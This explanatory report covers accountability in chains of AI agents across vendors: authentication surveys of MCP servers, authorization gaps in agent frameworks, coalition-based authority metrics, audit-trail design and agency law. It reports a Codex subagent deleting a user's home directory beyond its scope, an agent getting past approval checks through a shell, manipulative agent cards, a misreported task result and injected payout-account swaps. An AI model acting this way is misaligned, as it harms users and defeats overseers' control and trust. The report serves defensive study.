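They did not count how many agents sign their cards or require authentication. AgentLair (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that most cards ask for bearer tokens and almost none carry a signature. This is weak evidence, but a low rate of signing would be unsurprising because A2A makes signing optional.

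The evidence on MCP servers is better. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, collected 28,715 candidates from two search engines for internet-connected devices and sent each one an MCP greeting. They confirmed 7,973 live servers:

| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
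| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, so the first row looks worse than it is. But one was an MCP server that a company meant for internal use. The company had connected it to its customer records and forgotten to add a login. Anyone who found the server could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

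Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers in full. Of these, 81 used a further authorization to reach another service, such as a code-hosting site or a messaging platform. These 81 are in the same position as the proxy in the confused deputy attack that MCP's security guidance describes. All 119 had at least one security flaw, and 96.6 percent had a flaw in how they automatically register new applications. But the sample probably leans toward weaker servers. The researchers could test only servers that allow automatic registration, and had to drop 316 others because of strict corporate access controls.

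Totals also depend on where researchers look. *Exposed by Design* (2026) drew on eleven kinds of source in July 2026 and confirmed 640 production MCP servers, less than a tenth of the number Zhou and colleagues found.

Public registries of agents can be even less reliable. ERC-8004 is a protocol for listing agents on blockchains, where strangers can look up one another's reputations before doing business. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) covers every registration and review on the three blockchains that hosted it up to May 13, 2026, and reports far fewer working agents than registrations. Between 59.2 and 90.6 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of being fake accounts under common control. On one of the three, these reviewers affected the displayed reputations of 96.2 percent of rated agents, so an assistant would learn almost nothing about vendor B from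 its score there.

### What frameworks leave to the developer

Many developers build agents on a framework, a code library that connects a language model to tools and other agents. Two audits in 2026 examined what these frameworks check before carrying out a model's request.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public source code of the frameworks LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has. By default, none checks whether a particular call, with the values the model supplied, is allowed.

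When an agent calls a tool to change a merchant's payout account, the framework running the agent confirms that the tool exists and, in common cases, that the account number has the right format. It does not confirm that the account belongs to the merchant. Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared call that replaced a merchant's account with an attacker's, and LangChain executed it against a simulated payment system.

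Mellafe Zuvic then routed the same call through ScopeGate, a separate layer of ordinary code that checks values against lists and limits the operator has set in advance. ScopeGate blocked the call because the new account was not on the list. An early version of ScopeGate was meant to block amounts above a ceiling, but it let through the special value "not a number", which a computer never treats as greater than anything. After a correction, none of 48 specially crafted calls got through.

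Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assumed that an attacker completely controls the output of the agent's model, and asked whether anything outside the model would still confine the agent. They considered four attacks, which were misuse of legitimate authority, reuse of a stolen token, escalation to wider permissions, and takeover of a subagent. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. By default, the three frameworks stopped none of the attacks. MCP offers partial protection against stolen tokens because each token specifies its recipient, but it has no rule for narrowing authority from one agent to the next.

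Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem. They built a defense that limited a compromised subagent to an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 in the unprotected setup. That difference is weak evidence about real systems, because they chose the number of actions and designed the unprotected setup to pass one broad credential to every agent.

The finding about defaults is better supported, because two independent audits reached it and both included LangGraph. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system and that developers can add their own checks, so the finding doesn't mean the frameworks are defective. Stripe's servers may also apply checks that its public code doesn't show. Neither audit measured how many companies add checks in practice, so vendor A would have to ask vendor B whether it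 does.

### Which participants can act alone

Even when a product has controls, their names can be misleading. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, propose a way to measure what the controls achieve. They list outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords. They then work out which participants, including the user, the main agent, its helpers and any reviewer, could together bring about each outcome.

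The central idea is the minimal coalition, a group that can produce the outcome but could not do so without every one of its members. If vendor B's agent can release the 40 payments alone, then {vendor B's agent} is a minimal coalition. If the bank also insists on the manager's approval, the minimal coalition becomes {vendor B's agent, manager}. Three measures follow, for a list of n outcomes:

- System authority, v, is the share of the n outcomes that at least one coalition can produce.
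- Authority separation, m̄, is the average size of the smallest coalition, taken over the outcomes that are possible.
- The authority of one participant p is a(p) = (1/n) Σ 1/d(p, x), where d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for outcome x that includes p. An outcome that p cannot help to produce adds zero.

Chen and colleagues applied this to three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode, with 599 outcomes and 13 combinations of settings. These are some of the results:

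| Product and setting | Possible outcomes | Average participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, default with a model as reviewer | 552 | 2.837 |

With approvals on, Codex's main agent can produce 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user. The average number of parties needed per outcome is therefore (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467. The agent's own authority, counting each shared outcome as half, is (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764. Full access adds only two outcomes, but it lets the agent produce all 599 without asking anyone.

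OpenCode's plan mode allows exactly the same possible outcomes as its build mode. It stops the main agent from editing files in the normal way, but the agent can still run commands that change files or ask a helper to change them. Gemini CLI's plan mode removes the command line, which cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

The results for helpers matter most for delegation. Helpers that Codex starts inherit the main agent's permissions, so each also scores 0.764 with approvals on and 1 with full access. In OpenCode, a helper meant for exploring code can produce all 537 outcomes alone. This satisfies the rule of attenuation, because no helper has more authority than its parent, but each extra agent adds another participant that can do the damage alone. A mandatory reviewer has the opposite effect. Adding one to Gemini CLI's default mode raised the average number of participants needed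 to produce an outcome by almost one.

Chen and colleagues also found ways around some approvals. Codex normally sends certain forced deletions for review, but an agent could open a command shell and type the deletion there, where Codex did not check again. This let the agent delete files inside the project folder without review. A sandbox, which limits what any running program can reach, still blocked deletions outside the folder. OpenCode had a similar gap and no sandbox. The researchers reported both problems to the developers in September 2026.

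The measures describe what participants could do but not how likely they are to do it, so a reviewer who approves everything counts as much as a careful one. The method also requires knowing every route to an outcome, which is feasible for one product with readable source code but hard for a chain of vendors. A bank could still calculate, for example, which coalitions can release a payment from its own accounts and whether any participant can do so alone.

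### One company's experience with A2A

The cloud data company Eon built Buzz, an assistant that answers questions about a business's own data. Buzz passes each question to a specialist agent, and about twenty of these agents run in the same service. Rachel Neriya Schifter of Eon describes the system in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*.

Three kinds of specialist agent had to run separately from Buzz. A triage agent holds live-system credentials that Buzz should not have. Another agent manages the definitions of a customer's data and needs updates on its own schedule. Customers build the third kind themselves, and Eon will never see the code. Eon could have written a private interface for the first two, but it needed a common protocol for the customers' agents, so it chose A2A.

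Agent Cards were the most useful part. A customer's administrator enters an address and credentials, Buzz reads the agent's card, and the next question can go to that agent. The card's description influences when Buzz uses the agent, and the Einstein card is written to exploit this. Eon added a switch that lets an administrator stop Buzz from choosing an agent automatically while keeping it available on request. Eon also checks every address it receives to prevent people from using Buzz to reach internal systems.

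Eon found that A2A had no dedicated place for the identity of the person asking. Without that identity, the remote agent would answer as if a generic service had asked. This affected the answers as well as security, because a term like "active customer" can mean different things to different teams.

Eon put the user's identity in the context identifier that A2A uses to group messages. The identifier has the form ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}, and the remote agent extracts the user and session from it. The agent then reads the data catalog with that user's token, so the answer uses only catalog data the user is permitted to access.

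This works because Eon controls both ends, whereas an outside agent might ignore or reject the identifier. Eon's system relies on the user's token for proof, since any caller could write a different name in the identifier. Vendor B could not put the finance manager's name in an identifier and expect the bank to accept it as authority.

Schifter thought the biggest gap was provenance. If Buzz reports that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, a colleague who sees the number needs to be able to check it, and A2A did not carry enough information for that. Eon wrote its own extension, which sends a structured record called DataContext along with the text of the answer. But there is no public registry where another company's agent could look up what the extension means, and Eon would like the A2A project to create one. Until then, a customer's agent can use the record only if its developer already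 knows the format.

Microsoft's *Passing Context Between Agents in Multi-Agent A2A Systems* (2026) deals with a related problem. An agent can't properly answer a follow-up question unless it knows what the user discussed with the previous agent.

Schifter writes that A2A added new kinds of failure, but that Eon would choose it again because customers can now connect agents without waiting for Eon to change its software. This is one company's account, published on the blog of the foundation that hosts A2A, so its criticisms are more credible than its praise. The criticisms also match what the specification leaves out.

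### A deleted home directory

Incident reports can show that a failure is possible and sometimes explain how it happened, but they can't establish how common it is. Companies and users decide which failures to publish and seldom release complete records, and nobody counts the delegated tasks that went well.

In July 2026, a user asked a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory. A subagent ran a command that deletes a folder and its contents, and destroyed most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* recounts the case from published statements and adds that similar reports followed, including one of a lost production database. OpenAI confirmed the behavior and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorized. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had warned in the model's documentation that it could go beyond what a user intended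 and take destructive actions.

The user delegated the cleanup to one agent, which delegated part of it to a subagent. The request limited the work to "this directory only", but the software did not enforce that limit, so the subagent could use ambient authority over everything else on the computer. *AuthorityLens* is consistent with this account. In the versions of Codex that Chen and colleagues tested, a subagent with full access could delete files outside the project folder without the user's approval, but it needed the user's consent under the setting that asks for approval.

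The account doesn't establish whether the main agent left the limit out of its handoff or the subagent received the limit and went ahead anyway. A better handoff would have helped only in the first case.

The user could see the damage only after the files were gone. OpenAI could investigate the cause because it had built both the model and the software that started the subagent. If the subagent had belonged to another vendor, OpenAI might have seen only a task marked completed.

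### Stolen tokens at Drift

Salesloft's Drift is a chat product that companies put on their websites to talk with potential customers. Many of these companies also gave Drift OAuth tokens to access Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. In August 2025, attackers obtained the tokens from Drift and used them to export data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of organizations. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which investigated the theft, reported that the attackers then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20, about twelve days after the thefts began.

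Each customer had delegated access to its records to Drift. Only Drift was supposed to use that access, but someone else did. Salesforce honored the requests because they carried valid tokens. The export left traces in the customers' own Salesforce logs, but customers had to know to look for them because the requests came under the name of an application they had approved.

One way to tell a failure of delegation from an ordinary theft is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if every agent had done exactly what its user wanted. The Codex user would have kept the files, but the Drift customers would still have lost their data, because the attackers did not need to mislead the chat agent or even use it. The 5,000 customer records on the open server would also have been exposed, because its owner had not required a login.

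Delegation still made the Drift theft much larger, because one vendor held standing access to the records of hundreds of customers. An invoice-checking company like vendor B could be in the same position. Tokens with narrow permissions and short lifetimes would reduce what a thief could take. Tying tokens to keys is less certain to help, because in Dantuluri and Sundi's defense, a stolen token still worked once the attacker could also present the identity of the program it belonged to.

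Neither incident involved one company's agent misleading another's, and Palo Alto Networks knew of no real case of the attack it had demonstrated over A2A. One likely reason is that few companies connect their agents to those of other vendors, as Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026. Another is that such failures may be hard to recognize. If the bank paid the 40 invoices too early, the bank's records would contain a valid request from vendor B and vendor A's records would contain a completed task, so the finance manager might report the early payment as a billing error.

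## Whether an audit trail can be rebuilt across companies

Suppose the bank pays the 40 invoices at 10:04 without the finance manager's approval, and $18,400 for invoice 17 goes to a fraudster's account. The manager's company hires an investigator to find out what happened. Vendor A, vendor B and the bank each have a log of their own part.

The quickest method would be to ask the agents. But an agent will confidently explain why it made a transaction, and that explanation is worth very little in a dispute, according to Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*. The *MasDrift* lead agent that wrongly reported a child's medical record as unsent is one example. Neely would start with who authorized the transaction, within what limits, and what happened. For this payment, the investigator would need at least the following:

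| Question | Record needed | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| What did the manager ask for, and on what conditions? | The original instruction | Vendor A |
| What did the assistant tell vendor B? | The handoff, as sent and as received | Vendors A and B |
| What was vendor B allowed to do? | The credential and each narrowing of it | The credential's issuer and the bank |
| Was that permission in force at 10:04? | Every grant, change and withdrawal, in order | The manager's company |
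| Did anyone approve this batch? | The approval and the exact batch it covered | The approval service |
| Why did invoice 17 pass the check? | The order and account number that vendor B compared | Vendor B |
| Where did the money go? | The payment instruction and the ledger entry | The bank and the payee's bank |

R8, Reece's requirement for tamper-evident records that fit together, is weaker than most of the others. Reece says a solution "should" meet R8 and R9 but "must" meet the other eight.

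Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an individual draft at the IETF, propose four types of record:

- Interaction records cover prompts, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents.
- Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, with its scope and constraints.
- Authorization transition records show each change in a permission, such as a grant, an approval or a withdrawal.
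- Action records show what happened at the point where a call took effect.

Each participant records its own part, and the bank records the request as it arrived, however vendor B describes it. The investigator can then compare these records. If vendor A's copy of the handoff contains "pay nothing before approval" and vendor B's doesn't, one copy is wrong. To tell which, the investigator needs evidence such as vendor B's signature on the message it received.

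Consumers could use such records too. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. The request went through the user's own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the user can't tell which of the three to ask for a refund.

### Linking the records

The investigator first has to find the relevant entries in three logs. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, provides a header for this, with a 32-character trace identifier that stays the same throughout a job and a 16-character identifier for the calling step. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source toolkit, records the steps under these identifiers. If all three companies kept the same trace identifier, one search in each log would find every entry for the batch, and the step identifiers would show which call led to which.

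But the header is unsigned text, so any sender can copy or invent one. Vendor B could attach this job's identifier to an unrelated request, or start a new trace when it calls the bank, which would make the payment look as if it began with vendor B. A new trace isn't necessarily suspicious, because the standard lets a company start one at its boundary for security. Engineers also built tracing to find slow or broken software, so they often keep only a sample of traces, which may not include the disputed payment.

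Kühlewind and Birkholz consider Trace Context a possible basis but would add information about who is acting, for whom, through which agents and with what permission. Companies could send this information in headers or inside an access token. The token is safer because its issuer signs the contents, so vendor B couldn't change the identifier without invalidating the token.

Their draft includes sample records that all have the trace identifier "trace-abc". The samples are separate illustrations with placeholder values, but they make a good exercise if read as a single run:

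1. At 10:00, an agent creates a calendar event.
2. At 10:01, the agent gives a subagent permission to send email.
3. At 10:02, the user approves a change in the agent's permission, from reading the calendar to reading and writing.

An auditor would ask how the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before it was allowed to, and where it got the authority over email that it passed on. None of the three records would look wrong on its own. But if they came from companies whose clocks differed by two minutes, the early calendar entry might not be a violation. Each record therefore also refers to an earlier event that led to it, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on timestamps alone.

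Some hops won't have a suitable token to carry this information. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the plans in May 2026, asked for guidance on chains in which some hops use cookies, API keys or a company's own session tokens. Many real chains probably include such a hop.

A trace shows the order of calls but not which data went into a result, and that matters for invoice 17. W3C PROV, a standard from 2013, represents the origin of data as a graph. Its nodes are entities (such as documents), activities and agents, and its links have meanings such as "used", "was generated by" and "acted on behalf of". Part of the graph for the payment might be:

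- The payment used the draft batch.
- The draft batch was derived from the verdict "invoice 17 verified".
- Vendor B's invoice check generated that verdict.
- The check used invoice 17 and purchase order 882.

The investigator can follow the links backward from the payment. The check used the invoice and the order but not the supplier register, which lists the correct account numbers. So either vendor B's agent never compared the account number with the register, or it did and nothing recorded the comparison.

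*PROV-AGENT* (Souza et al., 2025) extends the standard to agents by adding prompts, model responses and tool calls to the graph. Eon's DataContext record meets a similar need inside A2A. Such a graph can show that the text of invoice 17 was in the model's input. It is harder to determine whether a hidden instruction in that text caused the verdict, and Siu and colleagues had to assume an ideal function for this.

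### Detecting a changed record

Vendor B has a reason to improve its log after the loss. A hash chain can expose this. It uses digests like the one that ties an approval to an exact batch. A hash function H computes them, and in practice nobody can find two different texts with the same digest. Suppose vendor B's log has three entries:

- e₁: "10:01, received 40 invoices"
- e₂: "10:03, invoice 17, account number not checked"
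- e₃: "10:04, asked bank to process batch"

Each digest includes the one before it (‖ means joining two pieces of text):

h₁ = H(e₁)

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂)

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)

Vendor B signs h₃ and sends it to vendor A with the results. The next day, someone at vendor B changes e₂ to "account number matches". The investigator recomputes the chain from the log that vendor B now presents:

| Entry | Original digest | Recomputed digest |
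|---|---|---|
| e₁, unchanged | h₁ | h₁ |
| e₂, altered | h₂ | A different value, h₂′ |
| e₃, unchanged | h₃ | A different value, h₃′ |

The third digest changes even though the third entry did not, because the digest is computed partly from h₂′. Since h₃′ doesn't match the signed h₃ that vendor A kept, the investigator knows the log has changed. With only h₃ to compare, the investigator can't tell which entry changed. If vendor A had also kept h₁ and h₂, the first mismatch would show that e₂ had changed.

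Detecting a change to vendor B's log depends on someone outside vendor B having a digest from before the change. Otherwise vendor B can recompute the whole hash chain and sign it again. A hash chain also can't reveal an event that vendor B never logged or an entry that was false from the start.

Vendor B could also keep two logs from the start, and give vendor A the digest of one and the bank the digest of the other. A transparency log makes this much harder. Vendor B sends each signed statement to a separate operator, which adds it to a list that can only grow and returns a signed receipt. The IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) project is standardizing these statements and receipts.

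Such logs commonly arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single digest covers every entry. To prove that one entry is in the tree, the operator supplies one neighboring digest per level. A log of a million entries has about 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so the proof needs about 20 digests.

Once a statement has a receipt, nobody can plausibly deny that it existed with that content when the log accepted it. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that companies register consequential records before the records leave the system that made them, or as soon as the network allows. If vendor B first registered its account of the 10:03 check at noon, after the manager had complained, the receipt would prove only that the account existed at noon. Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest registering with several log operators and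 comparing the results, in case one operator is dishonest.

Some designs use a blockchain so that no single operator controls the list. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) favors this approach but acknowledges that a blockchain can't determine whether a model reasoned correctly or the information it retrieved was true. If vendor B registers "account number matches" at 10:03, the receipt is genuine even if the numbers don't match.

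Remote attestation provides evidence about the software that produced a record. A chip in vendor B's server computes digests of the software as it loads and signs them with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. A verifier compares the digests with those of known versions. The investigator could then establish that the server was running the published version of the invoice checker with logging switched on, rather than a modified version that skips some entries. This would not show that the checker judged invoice 17 correctly. If vendor B rents its language model from another company, the evidence from vendor B's server also doesn't cover the model.

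Kühlewind and Birkholz distinguish attestation, which addresses whether a record is authentic, from transparency, which addresses whether it existed as claimed. They also want the service that stores the records to be separate from the agent, because an agent that records itself cannot prove anything to an outsider. Alternatively, each agent could store its own records and send them over the existing connection to the agent it is dealing with. This would be easier to set up but would require more trust in each agent's operator.

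People's decisions need records as well. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony* presents CHAP as a companion to MCP. CHAP puts approvals, overrides and handoffs in a written form that others can replay and verify. For the 40 payments, the important fact is that there is no record of the manager's approval. The investigator can treat this as evidence that the manager did not approve them only if the approval service keeps complete records.

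### Four claims that look alike in a log

Suppose the bank's log has a permission from vendor B and, on the next line, the payment. It is tempting to conclude that the permission authorized the payment. That conclusion combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor B presented a permission | The request, signed with vendor B's key, in a tamper-evident log at the bank | Someone else may have used vendor B's key |
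| The permission was valid at 10:04 | The issuer's signature, plus a tamper-evident history of grants and withdrawals | A withdrawal may not have reached the bank yet |
| The permission governed the payment | A bank record that ties this payment to this permission, plus attestation that the payment software enforces the check | The payment may have gone through another login |
| The payment had the recorded effect | The bank's ledger and the payee's bank | A later reversal may be missing from the log |

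Trace identifiers and provenance graphs help the investigator find and arrange the evidence for all four claims but don't prove any of them. Hash chains and receipts protect the evidence against later changes. Vendor B's signature supports the claim that vendor B presented the permission, and the issuer's signature supports the claim that the permission was valid.

The claim that the permission governed the payment is the hardest to establish, because the investigator must also show that the payment didn't bypass the permission check. A valid token in the log doesn't prove this if the agent had another way into the account, so Reece would have the bank report "indeterminate" in such cases. Attestation can help if the bank's payment software has only one entry point and always checks permissions there, but the investigator would still need to know that no other software can move money from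 the account.

Payment systems already separate the fourth claim from the others to some extent, since a bank's ledger records money and not messages. Other actions are harder to confirm. If vendor B's log shows that an agent deleted the company's bank details after the check, any deletion would have happened inside vendor B's systems, so there may be no outside record to compare with the log.

All four claims could be true of the payment at 10:04 even though it broke the manager's condition. The company may have issued Vendor B a valid but overly broad permission to release payments, while "pay nothing before approval" existed only in a message. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, an auditor therefore compares the action with both the permission and the user's recorded intent. They do not claim to handle every case. Their architecture can't make a hostile service record what happened at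 its boundary or expose a fraud in which all the operators collude.

### Finding the agent at fault

Even with a complete and accurate log, it may be hard to tell which agent caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early benchmark for this, Who&When, built from logs of failed tasks in 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then tested how well language models could identify that error from the logs. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for the responsible agent and 14.2 percent for the exact step.

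Those percentages are out of date because the models that read the logs date from 2024 and early 2025. The *MasDrift* judge of 2026 had the narrower task of spotting lost conditions, and it missed about one in six. That miss rate is low enough for comparing designs over thousands of runs, but an investigator with a single disputed payment would want a person to read the messages too.

The definition of a decisive error also fits the payment example poorly. Suppose vendor A's assistant left out the approval condition, and the bank then released the batch without asking for approval. Correcting either mistake would have stopped the payment. Under the definition, the assistant's mistake is the decisive one because it came first, but the bank may have had the clearer duty to check. Deciding who should pay therefore takes more than finding a cause in a log.

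The Who&When logs came from whole systems, whereas an investigator of a cross-vendor chain may have only part of the trace. Suppose vendor B refuses to hand over its log. If the logs of vendor A and the bank are complete and show that both acted correctly, the investigator can blame vendor B by elimination, but can't identify the step that went wrong. If the assistant's handoff was ambiguous, elimination doesn't work. Vendor B's agent may have misread a handoff that most agents would have understood, or it may have asked a sensible question and received a bad answer from someone else. The remaining logs could be identical in both cases, so that no method of reading them could tell the two apart.

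A vendor also has an incentive to lose a log that shows it was at fault, unless its contract treats a missing record as evidence against it. A receipt from a transparency log would at least show that the record once existed.

### The IETF's session on auditing

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request to the IETF for a session that could lead to a new working group. It argues that system logs, tracing and authorization each capture one aspect of what an agent does, but that no common mechanism connects the user's intent, the delegation chain, the permissions and the resulting actions. The IETF declined the request on July 6.

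The session took place in November at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to find out whether people agree on a problem before it sets up a group to work on it. The agenda excluded presentations of proposed solutions. Of the 90 minutes, it set aside 40 for the charter and 15 for use cases, including one for end users and one for companies that set up cloud services.

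The September draft explains the difference between logging and auditing, which was the first item in Kühlewind's overview of the architecture. A traditional log might contain only "payment executed". An audit trail has to connect that event to the instruction, approvals and delegations behind it, in a form that convinces someone who doesn't trust the agent. The draft limits auditing to establishing afterwards what happened, and doesn't cover using the records to stop an action in progress. Such a trail would help the manager settle the dispute over invoice 17, but it would not have stopped the payment.

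The charter that Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz circulated in May proposed four products: an architecture, data formats for the records, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and advice on deployment. The group would not write audit policies or compliance rules, so a company could adopt every format and still record too little. Leaving those rules to others seems sensible, though, since banks and airlines need different rules but could use the same format for a delegation record.

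### What a complete trail reveals

A trail that lets an investigator reconstruct the manager's purpose may let everyone else in the chain do so too. The manager may be delaying payments because the company is short of cash, which its bank would want to know. Or the manager may suspect one supplier of fraud, and vendor B may also work for that supplier.

The risk is greater for individuals. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), written after the San Francisco meeting, compares a person who visits several airline websites with one who delegates the search to an agent. The agent's instructions might mention a medical condition, a price limit and a job interview that must be kept from the person's employer. Nobody in the transaction needs all of that information. Flanagan particularly worries that identifiers meant to establish trust in an agent could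 let different services connect one person's activities, much as tracking across websites does now.

Kühlewind and Birkholz take the objection seriously. They note that even without any message content, a shared trace reveals that a larger job exists, roughly how big it is and which agents took part earlier. Companies already use such data from ordinary tracing to profile accounts, and attackers use it for reconnaissance. The draft suggests several remedies, to which selective disclosure can be added:

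| Remedy | What it hides | What it costs an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Register only a hash and keep the content elsewhere | The wording of instructions and answers | The hash is of little use if the holder deletes the content |
| Use a different identifier for each service | Links between one user's activities | Someone has to keep a list that matches the identifiers |
| Encrypt the identifier so that only an auditor can read it | The link between records, from everyone else | The companies must choose the auditor in advance |
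| Replace the list of earlier agents with a code at the company's boundary | Who took part earlier | Only the originating company can look up the code |
| Disclose selected fields of a signed record | Every field the recipient doesn't need | Each recipient sees only part of the record |

If a public log contains the hash of an eight-digit account number, an ordinary computer can recover the number within minutes by trying all 100 million possibilities. The usual fix is to add a long random value, called a salt, to the number before hashing.

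Selective disclosure uses the same technique. The issuer hashes each field of a record with its own salt and signs the list of hashes. The holder can then reveal one field and its salt, and the recipient hashes the two together and checks that the result is on the signed list. SD-JWT, an IETF format, works this way. The manager's company could sign a record with separate fields for the task, the approval condition and the reason for the check. The bank would see the approval condition, vendor B would see the task and the condition, and an investigator could later see all three.

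A receipt still shows that an interaction took place at a certain time, even when the log contains only a hash. Replacing the earlier agents with a code also gives the originating company control over part of the evidence. That is acceptable when the company is the victim, as it is with invoice 17. But if the bank suspected that someone at the company had set up the fraud, it would have to ask the company to reveal who took part.

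## Who answers for a chain in law and contract

The manager's company cannot inspect vendor B's agent, but it may be able to make vendor B pay for that agent's mistakes. That risk gives vendor B a reason to be careful even when nobody is watching. Courts have decided few if any disputes over chains of AI agents, so lawyers must reason from general rules. The closest cases involve one company and one program. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave wrong advice about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

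### When a human agent appoints another

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarizes the rules US courts generally follow. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. An agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so. According to UpCounsel's *Subagents*, this authority can be given expressly by the principal, implied by industry custom, or created by an emergency that makes the appointment necessary.

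A valid appointment has three effects:

- The subagent owes duties to both the agent and the principal, including loyalty and obedience to lawful instructions.
- The agent who made the appointment answers to the principal for the subagent's conduct.
- What the subagent does within its authority binds the principal.

An agent has actual authority to act if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority if the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that it may act. An agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that principals who want to escape liability usually argue that the agency never existed or that the agent exceeded its authority.

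### Software in the agent's place

The duties do not carry over to software. Agency rests on an agreement, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software, unlike a person, does not agree to be under anyone's control. According to Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025), human agents are always liable for harm they wrongfully cause, even if the principal is liable too. A program has no money and nobody can sue it, so a person or company has to answer for the harm instead.

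The rules on authority carry over more easily because the vendors are legal persons, even though their programs are not. A court could treat vendor A as the company's agent, vendor B as a subagent and the programs as their tools. Much would depend on the contracts. If vendor A only licenses software that the manager's company runs, the assistant's message to vendor B is probably the company's own message, and vendor A is not an agent. If vendor A handles payments as a service, it looks more like an agent that must answer for vendor B.

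Scholars disagree about whether existing agency law is enough, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews several of their positions. Lior would amend the law to recognize programs as agents, but worries about how to identify the principal. Vendor B's agent, for instance, might be acting for the manager's company, for vendor A or for vendor B itself. Supporters of "Law-Following AIs" would give programs legal duties without making them legal persons, and would design them to refuse illegal orders. Another scholar doubts that the rewards and penalties that influence human agents would work on programs, and would have the parties share liability.

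Whether the law treats a program as an agent or a tool matters most when a company argues that the program exceeded its authority. A company can plausibly argue this about a person it hired, but less easily about a tool it chose and configured. Recognizing programs as legal agents could therefore give companies a new way to avoid paying.

### The early payment

The manager had forbidden payment before approval, so the assistant had no actual authority to order it. Whether the payment still binds the company depends largely on what the bank had seen. If the company had issued a credential that let vendor B release payments, the bank could rely on it as the company's own statement, and the manager's private instruction would probably not help the company. If the credential covered only drafts, the bank could hardly have reasonably believed that vendor B could release money.

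Payment law can change this result. In the United States, a business usually bears the loss from an unauthorized transfer if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on.

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a withdrawal of authority takes effect when the agent has notice of it, but outsiders may rely on the agent's apparent authority until it is no longer reasonable to do so. If the bank's list of withdrawn permissions is a few minutes old, a payment the agent makes just after losing its permission might therefore still bind the company.

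A2A allows a message to leave out the manager's identity, which creates another risk. If vendor B does not know that the assistant acts for anyone else, the company is an "undisclosed principal". An undisclosed principal can't rely on private instructions that give its agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably expect. The company might therefore owe vendor B a fee even if the manager had told the assistant not to hire anyone.

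The table shows who would probably have to answer to the company for different mistakes:

| Mistake | Who would probably answer | What the company would need to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The bank paid on a credential that covered only drafts | The bank | The limits in the credential |
| The assistant left out the approval condition | Vendor A, up to any limit in its contract | The manager's instruction and the handoff |
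| Vendor B did not check an account number | Vendor A, if it is responsible for vendor B; possibly vendor B | What vendor B agreed to check and what it did |
| The company issued too broad a credential | Nobody else, in most cases | – |

### Losses that stay with the wrong party

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. An agent's provider would answer for actions beyond its permitted scope and for missing logs. The platform that receives the request would answer for careless authentication, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. Under this principle, vendor B would probably answer for invoice 17, because its agent could have compared the account number with the supplier register.

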